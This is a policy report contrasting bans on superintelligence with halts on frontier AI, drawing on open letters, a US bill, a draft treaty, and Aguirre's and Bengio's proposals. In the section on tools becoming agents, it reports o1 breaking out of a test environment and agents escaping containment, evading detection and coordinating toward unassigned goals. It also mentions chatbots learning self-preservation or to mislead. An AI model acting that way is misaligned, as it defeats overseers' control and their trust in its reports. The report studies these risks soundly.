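# Pausing the race to superintelligence or pausing AI development altogether: the distinction and its policy implications

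## What each kind of pause would stop

Several leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Scientists, politicians and members of the public have called on governments to stop them. Some fear mass unemployment or the loss of political freedoms, and some think superintelligence could cause human extinction. Many of them also value existing AI and would welcome advances such as better medical software. The policy question is whether a government can stop the race to superintelligence while letting other AI development continue.

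Some advocates want a law that bans only superintelligence, and think it could work. Others reply that such a law would fail unless it also stopped the training of all more capable general-purpose models. A third group would slow the development of those models without banning anything, and a fourth thinks any pause would do more harm than good.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "pause". In *Pause For Thought* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander summed up a September 2023 debate on the subject and reported that the participants could not agree on what the word meant. One of them, David Manheim, thought afterward that many opponents had argued against a policy the supporters were not proposing.

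### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks. For example, a single AGI system could do the work of both an accountant and a structural engineer to a professional standard. Superintelligence would be more capable than that. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A chess program that no grandmaster can beat falls far short of this because it can only play chess. A system that beat the best human specialists at drug design, hacking, persuasion and political strategy would be a much better candidate.

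Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models that exist at a given time, so the models it covers change. The term applied to OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 and to Astra, a later OpenAI model, in September 2026.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Many proposals for a pause rely on training compute because it roughly tracks how capable a model is. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) call it a good proxy for a model's power and suggest that a pause could apply to every training run above some threshold. But researchers keep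 finding better algorithms and data, so the same amount of compute yields a more capable model each year.

In recursive self-improvement, an AI designs and builds a better AI, which then does the same. For example, a model might find a more efficient training method, use it to train a successor, and leave the next round of research to that successor. Scher and colleagues think that once AI can automate AI research, this loop may produce substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years. The independent experts they cited in 2025 gave median dates between 2028 and 2033 for reaching that point.

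Some of this was already happening by late 2026. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Using AI to speed up AI research falls short of AI improving itself without human involvement.

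### Three scopes, four cases

A superintelligence-only ban would prohibit building superintelligence but leave other AI development lawful. A frontier halt would stop the training of more capable general-purpose models, but people could still use existing ones and developers could still build narrow AI (systems for a single kind of task). A total halt would stop all AI development, including narrow systems.

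The differences are easiest to see in particular cases.

| | Superintelligence-only ban | Frontier halt | Total halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A new model that reads cancer scans | Lawful | Lawful | Unlawful |
| Continued use of today's chatbots | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful, but without updates |
| A larger chatbot | Lawful if it falls short of superintelligence | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| A system that automates AI research | Depends on the wording of the ban | Unlawful | Unlawful |

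The cancer-imaging model is the easy case, since it does one job and is unlikely to lead to superintelligence. A frontier halt might still require some paperwork from its developers. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, have drafted an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would impose such a halt. It would allow training runs below 10²² FLOP without approval, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and ban anything larger. Imaging models are usually small by these standards, so most of a hospital research team's training runs would need no approval. The team would have to use a monitored facility if it wanted to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent (about $500,000 worth in 2025), in one place.

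Today's chatbots could keep running under all three kinds of pause. Scher and colleagues' draft lets companies keep running existing models, while inspectors check that the chips are being used to serve users rather than train new models. Even a total halt on development would leave existing software in place, although nobody could lawfully improve it.

A frontier halt would prohibit a developer from training a larger general-purpose chatbot next year, but a superintelligence-only ban would allow it unless the model might plausibly turn out to be superintelligent.

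Frontier halts also differ in how much training they would allow. The 2023 proposal described below would have let companies train anything up to the level of GPT-4. Scher and colleagues set their limit below some models already in use. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute to train as their limit allows, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. Companies could keep running both models, but nobody could train a new one on the same scale. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and they accept that their agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities".

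A frontier halt would plainly forbid building a system that automates AI research. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress before anyone builds an AGI that could do this work, and they would restrict research into algorithms as well as large training runs, because better algorithms can make models more capable with no extra compute. It is less clear whether a ban on superintelligence alone would cover such a system. A system could be excellent at AI research but mediocre at most other things, and so not meet the definition of superintelligence. A ban limited to that definition would allow it, even though it might be the fastest route to superintelligence.

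People who draft such bans therefore tend to include less advanced systems. The US bill of September 2026 would outlaw any system with "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and Reason pointed out that the bill's sponsors believe today's models can already automate such research. If so, a bill whose name mentions only superintelligence would ban frontier models already in use, which most frontier halts would not do.

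### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 bill

The modern argument over pausing began with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on March 22, 2023. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all key actors, and a government moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

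In this report's terms, the letter proposed a frontier halt with a time limit, though it has a reputation as a demand to stop AI. "This does not mean a pause on AI development in general", the signatories wrote, calling instead for a step back from a race towards ever-larger and less predictable models. They wanted research to focus on making existing systems more accurate, safe and trustworthy, and they looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which society would enjoy what it already had. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute added in its FAQs that the pause would not affect products already on the market and concerned only a very small pool of developers.

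The companies largely ignored the letter, according to Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025). Alexander wrote that many participants in the September debate had signed it, but that the organizers could not find anyone to defend a plain six-month pause. He called it a "watered-down compromise".

The next public statement avoided the problem by leaving policy out. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Executives building frontier models could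 sign because the sentence did not commit them to any particular law or to a pause of any scope. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a short preamble said the statement was meant to "open up discussion".

The debate that Alexander summarized took place that September. Participants argued over whether a pause could work at all, whether it would do good or harm, and when it should begin and end. Alexander sorted the proposals for a pause into four kinds:

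- A simple pause would begin at once and last six months or so.
- A surgical pause would wait until developers were on the verge of dangerous AI, and then last for as long as the more careful developers kept their lead over everyone else.
- A regulatory pause would end once governments had set up an agency able to vet new frontier models.
- A total stop would have no such exit, because its supporters think that a dangerous AI could fool the regulators, or do harm while still under test.

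Participants disagreed much less about what to forbid. They broadly accepted that a pause would ban frontier models, such as those trained with more compute than GPT-4, and that smaller models would remain legal or go through a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration. So "total stop" in that debate meant an indefinite halt to frontier models. It was not a total halt in the sense used in the table above, because a cancer-imaging model could have gone ahead.

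Alexander saw how a ban on training advanced models could lead to restrictions on ordinary computers. As algorithms and consumer hardware improve, people will eventually be able to train these models on ordinary computers, and a government that wanted to keep the ban would have to restrict those too. He thought governments would abandon the ban well before that.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition only on superintelligence and describes other AI tools favorably. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, placed it between the two 2023 texts. He wrote that it is more prescriptive than the extinction statement but does not call for a pause now or for an end to building ordinary AI.

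The US bill of September 2026 combined the two scopes. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a federal regulator had written safety rules. Their threshold for superintelligence is lower than the Institute's. In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the term covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is close to what most people call AGI.

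### Who wants a total halt

Hardly anyone in this debate calls for a total halt to AI development. The signatories of the 2023 letter said they were not asking for one. Scher and colleagues, whose draft is among the strictest, would keep current models running and leave small training runs unrestricted. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of his hopes for "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Another Sanders bill, announced in March in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop the construction of AI data centers but not AI development itself. The closest to an exception is a group Manheim came across in 2023 that wanted to roll AI back to before GPT-4. This would have taken away a chatbot that people were already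 using, which even a total halt to development would not necessarily do.

People mostly bring up a total halt when describing someone else's proposal. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, a post on X with 309,000 views said that "All AI development in the United States will be paused". Sanders's own post that day asked for a pause on "advanced AI development". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared the two posts in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He opposes the bill because he thinks it goes too far, but he was comfortable with Sanders's post and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary.

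The same confusion affects polling. The Future of Life Institute released a survey of US adults with its 2025 statement. Axios reported that 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI development, while Mowshowitz reported that the same 64% agreed with a prohibition on superintelligence. A respondent could easily favor one of these policies and reject the other.

That leaves the superintelligence-only ban and the frontier halt as the remaining options, and their supporters mainly disagree about whether a government could enforce the ban without ending up with the halt. Some critics of the 2025 statement assume that it could not. According to Mowshowitz, Sriram Krishnan called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Dean Ball said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply declared that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the condition that the prohibition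 should last until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, saying, "I don't understand how existing research could really proceed". He was presumably worried that researchers cannot learn whether such a system is safe without building something close to it, which a regulator who takes the ban seriously would have to stop.

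## The case for banning superintelligence and continuing with other AI

People who want to ban only superintelligence believe a government could enforce the ban and leave most other AI development alone. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Controllable AI systems can provide the benefits that people want from AI.
2. The gravest risks come from superintelligence.
3. A regulator can tell the two apart.
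4. So a government can ban superintelligence and let the rest continue.

Critics dispute all three premises, which later sections examine. The first fails if the benefits people care about most, such as cures for major diseases, require superintelligence. The second fails if less capable general-purpose models could already cause a catastrophe, as many supporters of a frontier halt believe. The third depends on whether a law can define superintelligence and whether limits on computing power and research can block it without blocking other AI. Even if all three premises hold, a ban would achieve little if rival states ignored it.

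Stuart Russell gives a shorter version of this argument in his endorsement of the essay *Keep the Future Human*. He writes that creating AGI is suicidal, that we are doing it for the enormous benefits we expect, and that we can get those benefits without it. Russell is writing about AGI, which most people would consider less advanced than superintelligence. Advocates of this position often switch between the two terms, partly because they expect AGI to improve itself into superintelligence.

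### Where Aguirre locates the danger

The essay that Russell endorsed sets out the argument in detail. Its author, Anthony Aguirre, is a physicist and the executive director of the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, starts by rejecting "human-level intelligence" as a yardstick, because people differ widely in what they can do and AI is far ahead of them at some tasks and behind at others. He rates systems on three properties instead:

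- Autonomy is how far a system can act without human oversight.
- Generality is how wide a range of tasks it can handle, including tasks that nobody trained it for.
- Intelligence is how well it performs those tasks.

Aguirre thinks AI is most dangerous when it is highly intelligent, general and autonomous. A chess program can play moves that no human could have predicted, but it can only play chess. A chatbot can give advice on almost any subject, but the user still has to act on it. A self-driving car acts by itself, but it can only drive. A system with all three properties could do whatever a skilled person can do, so companies want it, but it could also replace people altogether. It could also design better versions of itself. Aguirre expects competition between companies to push AI past human level even if nobody sets out to build superintelligence.

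Aguirre doesn't think people could control a superintelligence. He asks the reader to imagine a chief executive whose staff all work a hundred times faster than the executive does. A person in charge of a superintelligence would be in a worse position, which he compares to that of a fern trying to run General Motors. The analogy draws on Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from control theory which holds roughly that a controller needs as many possible responses as the system it controls has ways of varying. Aguirre writes that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact". In a footnote he explains that he hedges because researchers have not checked the formal results as thoroughly as they would a theorem in pure mathematics, and because he hopes that some very different kind of AI might have provable safety properties.

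Aguirre defines "full" AGI as a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which he notes no human can do. This definition is unusually demanding, and it is much closer to the previous section's definition of superintelligence than to the usual definition of AGI. He would ban full AGI and anything beyond it.

He calls everything outside the overlap Tool AI. He considers systems with only one of the three properties the least worrying. Those with two are more useful but riskier, and would take a lot of work to manage. He doesn't claim that tools are inherently safe, and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. Developers could also combine several limited components into a larger system whose workings people can follow, so that no single component comes close to AGI.

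In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he explains what he means by keeping such systems under control. People should make the important decisions themselves. When a system acts alone, its developer should be able to state and justify the probability that it will fail, as engineers do when they calculate a machine's mean time between failures. Ideally the developer would have a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but proofs about a large AI system are a much more ambitious goal.

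He argues for the first premise in the same chapter. The world already has nuclear physicists, biologists and doctors, and he thinks better tools would let them work much faster without an AI replacing them. He accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer to arrive, and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that humanity can still build AGI later if someone finds a safe way, and almost everyone will then share in the benefits, whereas nobody can undo a catastrophe. This is a good argument for waiting if the delay is short or the risk is high, though people who are already ill may not live to benefit.

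### Steering developers with liability and tiers

Aguirre would enforce the boundary with four measures. The law would require companies to report how much computing power they use, and it would cap that amount. The other two measures, liability and tiered regulation, are meant to make Tool AI the easier thing to build.

Aguirre would start with liability, because a legislature can clarify who pays for harm faster than it can set up a regulator. (The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force.) Under ordinary US rules, someone harmed by an AI system has to show that a company was at fault, which is hard when nobody fully understands how the system works and several companies were involved. For systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable, he proposes strict liability, meaning that companies pay for the harm whether or not they were careless.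 Liability would also be joint and several, so the victim could hold all the companies involved responsible and leave them to divide the cost. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, and could face criminal charges in the worst cases. The liability would not extend to ordinary users.

A developer could avoid these rules through a safe harbor, which would return it to ordinary fault-based liability. To qualify, it would have to show that its system is weak, narrow, passive, trained with relatively little compute, or safe and controllable to a guaranteed standard. The developer would present its evidence in a document called a safety case, which a government agency or an accredited auditor would accept or reject.

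A company that wants to sell AI to hospitals could build a general agent that reads records, orders tests and negotiates with insurers, and then pay for any harm the agent causes. Or it could build a program that only reads scans, and face the same rules as other medical software. Aguirre hopes enough companies would choose the narrower product, and that none would build full AGI until they could make it trustworthy.

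Liability is limited here because a company cannot compensate anyone for a disaster that bankrupts it or kills everyone. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks in the long run. He would add rules that get stricter depending on how many of the three properties a system is strong in. A system strong in none would face no requirements. If it were strong in one, its developer might need an approved safety case before release, depending on the risk. If it were strong in two, the developer would have to register the training with the government, and would need a safety case and independent audits before release. If it were strong in all three, a regulator would have to approve the safety plan before training began, and the finished system would need a guaranteed limit on its risk and an off-switch that nobody can remove. Any model above the compute caps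 would be unlawful until governments agreed to raise the caps.

His published examples are enough to place some real systems in this scheme.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Low | Low | High | 1 |
| GPT-4 | Low | High | Low | 1 |
| MuZero, which learns games without being told the rules | Low | High | High | 2 |

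Aguirre rates GPT-4 low in intelligence because he compares its performance with that of human experts. AlphaFold and MuZero rate low in autonomy under his definition because neither takes complex actions in the real world.

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, is a harder case. Aguirre lists it among systems with high intelligence, and as a language model it is also general. If a developer gives it tools and lets it carry out long tasks unsupervised, it has all three properties and belongs in the top licensed tier. His scheme would therefore heavily regulate some general-purpose models long before they reached superintelligence. A company could still train a more capable model if it satisfied the regulator and stayed under the caps, so the proposal falls somewhere between a superintelligence-only ban and a frontier halt.

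### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence is far simpler. Its single-sentence demand is for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". Both conditions have to hold, so neither scientific agreement nor public support would be enough on its own to lift the ban. In a short preamble, the institute first says that other AI could bring "unprecedented health and prosperity".

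The Future of Life Institute released the statement on October 22, 2025, and its *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reports almost 65,000 signatures within about a month. The total later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition run by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

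The signatories span a wider political range than those of the earlier letters. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed. So did the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the pope, and Prince Harry. Neither the newsletter nor the press release names the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, who all signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023.

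The signatories don't all want the same thing. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), includes comments from several of them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary". Bengio wrote about what scientists must work out to "safely advance toward superintelligence", so he seems to see the ban as a step toward building it. Russell said the proposal was not a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense, but simply a requirement for adequate safety measures. Someone who never wants superintelligence and someone who wants it built safely can both sign, because neither expects the conditions to be met soon.

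The statement also leaves open who would judge whether a scientific consensus exists, how to measure public buy-in, and which work developers would have to stop in the meantime. It describes superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release uses "most", a threshold that systems would reach sooner. The Center for AI Safety reported that Dean Ball and others criticized the statement for giving no details of how a moratorium would work. Scott Alexander and others replied that a public consensus gives people a reason to work out the details. This is a fair defense of a petition, but the statement offers little evidence for the third premise because signatories didn't have to agree on where the boundary lies.

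### Scientist AI

Bengio has been working on a technical version of the same idea. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose "Scientist AI", a system that would understand the world extremely well but have no goals of its own.

They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to a system). They think an AI needs all three to escape human control dangerously, so developers can keep raising its intelligence if they remove its goals and restrict what it can do. Unlike Aguirre's list, theirs puts no limit on generality, so a Scientist AI could answer questions about anything.

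The design has two components. A world model generates theories that might explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. It doesn't pick the best theory and discard the others. In symbols, the probability of answer *Y* to question *X*, given data *D*, is

P(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *T*) × P(*T* | *D*)

where the sum runs over all the theories *T*. The last term is the weight of each theory, which is higher if the theory fits the data well and can be stated briefly.

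For example, suppose a doctor asks whether a new drug will damage the liver, and two theories explain the trial results equally well, but only one predicts damage. A neural network with ordinary training might settle on the other theory and report that the drug is safe. A Scientist AI should put the probability of damage at about one half.

Bengio and colleagues contrast this with the way developers train chatbots. A chatbot first learns to imitate human writing and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation from it. Developers then reward it for answers that people like, which may teach it to please or mislead them. A Scientist AI would instead treat what people write as evidence to be explained. If many people in its training data assert that the Earth is flat, it would look for the most likely explanation, which is probably that they are mistaken.

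The researchers propose three uses for the system. Scientists could use it to form hypotheses and design experiments. It could act as a guardrail on other AI by blocking proposed actions that it estimates are too likely to cause harm. And it could help build superintelligence more safely.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) presents a formal argument that such a predictor would be safe. It requires that training never reward the predictor for the consequences of its predictions. To cause a disaster despite a guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many different questions. Such predictors should be rare among all possible ones, and nothing in the training would favor them. Under stated assumptions, the paper proves that training has only a small probability of producing one.

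The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The researchers argue that dangerous predictors are rare, but they do not prove it. They also specify what the step that separates facts from mere claims must achieve, but they provide no algorithm for it. The result does not cover harm from honest mistakes or deliberate misuse of the system.

No one had shown by then that the method works at scale. In an April 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said the next year or two would require a lot of engineering. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build Scientist AI, planned to train small models and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It had raised about $35 million, while a frontier-scale model would cost billions. In September Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars, according to LawZero (2026), which is a large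 sum for safety research but still well short of the cost of a frontier model.

Scientist AI is also hard to reconcile with the statement that Bengio signed. If the project fully succeeded, it could produce a system that has no goals but outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The statement defines superintelligence by performance alone, so it would forbid this system along with dangerous ones until the statement's two conditions were met. Under Aguirre's scheme, the system might qualify for a safe harbor because it is passive. The two best-known proposals for separating good AI from bad therefore differ on whether to allow a very capable system that only answers questions.

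### Tools that become agents

The main objection to this case is that AI systems built as tools won't remain tools. Once people have a system that gives good advice, they will connect it to other software and let it act on that advice itself.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, is an early and influential version of the argument. It replies to Holden Karnofsky, who had suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates and displays the best route but lets the driver decide whether to take it. Karnofsky pointed out that an agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the result. He found this reassuring because programmers can leave out the second step, but anyone who has the tool can add it back.

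Gwern gives two reasons to expect that they will. The first is economic. A company that insists on human approval may lose to one that doesn't. If a human takes up half the time of every decision in a trading system, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. As the software improves, the human accounts for more of the delay while contributing less of the skill. In chess tournaments where people played with computer assistance, the human partner was valuable at first. By around 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

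The other reason is that agents may be smarter than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to spend on a problem, while a pure tool has to work with what it is given. Gwern adds that an agent can always act as a tool by declining to take actions, so in principle the best agent is at least as good as the best tool.

The history of language models gives some support to both sides. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model trained only to predict text has no goals until developers add them through further training, so a great deal of ability can come from prediction alone. But Aguirre attributes the big improvement in reasoning around the start of 2025 partly to more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a goal, and that is roughly what we would expect from Gwern's argument.

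In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers can't get docile tools just by wanting them, because training an AI to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. They describe how OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix a test that wasn't working. They add that AI companies are trying to build agents because their customers want them.

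By 2026 the commercial part of the prediction had largely come true. In March 2025, Aguirre could still describe general-purpose AI as mostly tool-like, although companies were already calling 2025 the year of the agent. In an April 2026 interview with Wiblin, Bengio acknowledged that agents with goals are what "the world is demanding and building". By September, his *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* was describing incidents in which agents had escaped containment, tried to evade detection and coordinated toward goals that nobody had given them.

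LawZero has changed direction too. Bengio told Wiblin that after the guardrail, the next step is an agentic version of Scientist AI. The system would use its own predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve the user's goal safely, then act on that estimate. He believes the safety guarantees can carry over to the agent. But the July paper covers only the predictor, and Bengio and colleagues state in it that their guarantees do not prevent someone from using the predictor as part of an agent. Even the leading advocate of non-agentic AI now plans to build agents, though he would say that his would be much safer than the ones on sale.

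Supporters of the narrow ban have a partial answer in Aguirre's scheme. Aguirre counts a system as highly autonomous if people can easily make it so, whether or not its developer sells it as an agent. To get the safe harbor for passive systems, a developer would have to show that the system could do little by itself "even under modest modification". His liability rules also address the point about markets, since they would make agents more expensive to sell.

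But closing the loophole makes the law much broader. If a regulator has to judge a model by what users could turn it into, few capable general-purpose models would count as passive. Aguirre admits in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models with a limited ability to plan, or building question-answering systems that avoid questions about what to do. Either would make Tool AI less useful than he promises.

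The objection is weaker against a ban on superintelligence alone. An agent that books flights or fixes software may be autonomous and general, but it isn't superintelligent, so the ban would leave it on the market. AI research is the exception, because a company could turn a lawful tool into an agent that designs better AI, and the regulator would need some way to detect this inside the company.

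### Whether a narrower demand wins more support

Supporters of a narrow ban also argue that more people will back it because it lets them keep the AI they like. The breadth of the 2025 coalition is some evidence for this. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Several of them praised AI tools while rejecting superintelligence. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, for example, wanted developers to build tools that cure diseases "rapidly".

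The statement also attracted more than twice as many signatures as the 2023 letter that asked for a pause on models beyond GPT-4, but the comparison is weak because many more people had used AI and were worried about it by 2025, and Ekō supplied some of the names. A clearer sign of what the narrow demand achieves is that Bannon and Rice both signed, though they have very little else in common.

Polling is a better guide to the wider public's views, but the Future of Life Institute's national survey isn't conclusive. Hardin reports that 64% of US adults in the survey thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation of AI, and 5% supported the current state of unregulated development. In a separate poll of US voters, which the institute reported the same month, nearly 70% of respondents, and 70% of Republicans,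 thought oversight of AI companies was extremely or very important.

The wording of the question behind the 64% figure matters a lot, because it attaches a condition that sounds hard to refuse. Anyone who disagrees seems to favor building something that scientists consider unsafe. The question also doesn't mention downsides, such as slower medical progress or the chance that China builds superintelligence first. Regulation drew more support than the ban, which is unsurprising because "robust regulation" can cover a very wide range of policies.

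Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% who like the status quo from 100%. But the other 95% include people who had no opinion and people who would be happy for the race to continue under a few safety rules. The 64% figure is a more reasonable measure of support for a ban.

These results show that a majority of Americans will endorse a conditional ban on superintelligence when a pollster describes one, but not that fewer would endorse a halt to all more capable general-purpose models. To test that political claim, a pollster would have to describe both policies to the same people, or one policy to each random half of a sample, and compare the answers. None of these results comes from such a comparison.

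Support for the narrow demand may also shrink once legislators draft it as law. The statement's signatories could agree on it because it left out enforcement. The Sanders-Casar bill had to define which systems it would ban, and even Gary Marcus, who is open to a temporary pause, opposed it.

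## The case for halting all advances in general-purpose AI

Some people who have tried to draft a treaty banning superintelligence have concluded that it would have to cover much more than superintelligence. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) share the aim of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and present their draft agreement as an example of what the statement's prohibition could look like in practice. But the draft's limit on training is below the level of some models already in use.

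They set the limit this low because they think nobody could recognize superintelligence in time. Their draft counts an AI as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Regulators couldn't tell from the training plans whether a system would meet that definition, and waiting until it was finished would be too late. So the draft bans superintelligence along with any activity that would "materially advance toward" it. The authorities would also assume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, even if the developer only wanted a better chatbot.

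Scher and colleagues compare a treaty on superintelligence with an existing treaty on laser weapons designed to blind people. The laser treaty forbids countries to use or transfer the weapons, but it wouldn't stop an engineer from making one by accident. They think a treaty on superintelligence has to prevent accidents too, because a single one could kill everyone.

### Why the halt would come before AGI

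The argument begins with the difficulty of predicting what a new model will be able to do. A company might expect its next model to be somewhat better at programming and find that it can also break into a power grid's control systems. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by their capabilities, but no one can measure those before training, so they chose a cautious limit on compute.

Uncertainty is a good reason to leave a safety margin, but it doesn't determine how wide the margin should be. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than the draft agreement allows, and none had caused a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues answer that algorithms keep improving, so a model trained at the compute limit when the agreement takes effect may be much more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2025. They describe their numbers as best guesses.

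The next step in the argument is that governments have to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it. Once it exists, governments would have to control how people use it as well as what they train. Controlling use is nearly impossible if the developer has published the model, because anyone can keep a copy. Even when models stay inside a company, inspectors can find out whether chips are training something new much more easily than they can find out what an existing model is doing.

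The last step concerns recursive self-improvement. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the harm that people do with very capable tools. They worry more about an AGI that automated AI research, because it might find better algorithms that make up for a shortage of chips, and a halt that began at AGI might then come too late.

This is the least certain step, since nobody has seen such a feedback loop run to completion. Automated researchers might have to wait for slow experiments, for example, which would give governments longer to react. But a government that relied on that delay and was wrong might be unable to correct its mistake.

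MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement describes catastrophe as the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify such a treaty. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

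These are opinions about something that has never happened, involving AI far more capable than today's. Someone who supports a superintelligence-only ban could accept the 10% figure and still want companies to release a better chatbot next year. The case for the wider halt therefore depends on the three steps above, especially on how little warning developers would get.

### What would stay lawful

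The draft agreement would leave existing models in use and let developers make modest changes to them. It also encourages AI research for specific applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modeling and robots that do particular jobs. A new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, could exempt projects such as self-driving cars and medical technology from the training limits. If neither the United States nor China vetoed the exemption, a carmaker might be able to train a driving system with more compute than any company could use for a new chatbot.

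The agreement would prohibit large training runs, major retraining of existing models, and research into better algorithms for general-purpose AI. It would also ban funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited research.

Many useful applications fall between the two groups. A company that builds a drug-discovery assistant on top of a general chatbot could keep selling it but couldn't replace the underlying chatbot with a better one. A program that predicts how a molecule will bind to a protein would be much less affected, because it doesn't need a general-purpose model.

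Scher and colleagues also considered a stricter agreement, in which governments would destroy existing AI chips and close the factories that make them. A country that wanted to break the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild the industry. They decided against this because they think inspectors can monitor the chips, and because destroying them would also end the safe uses of AI.

### How long the halt would last

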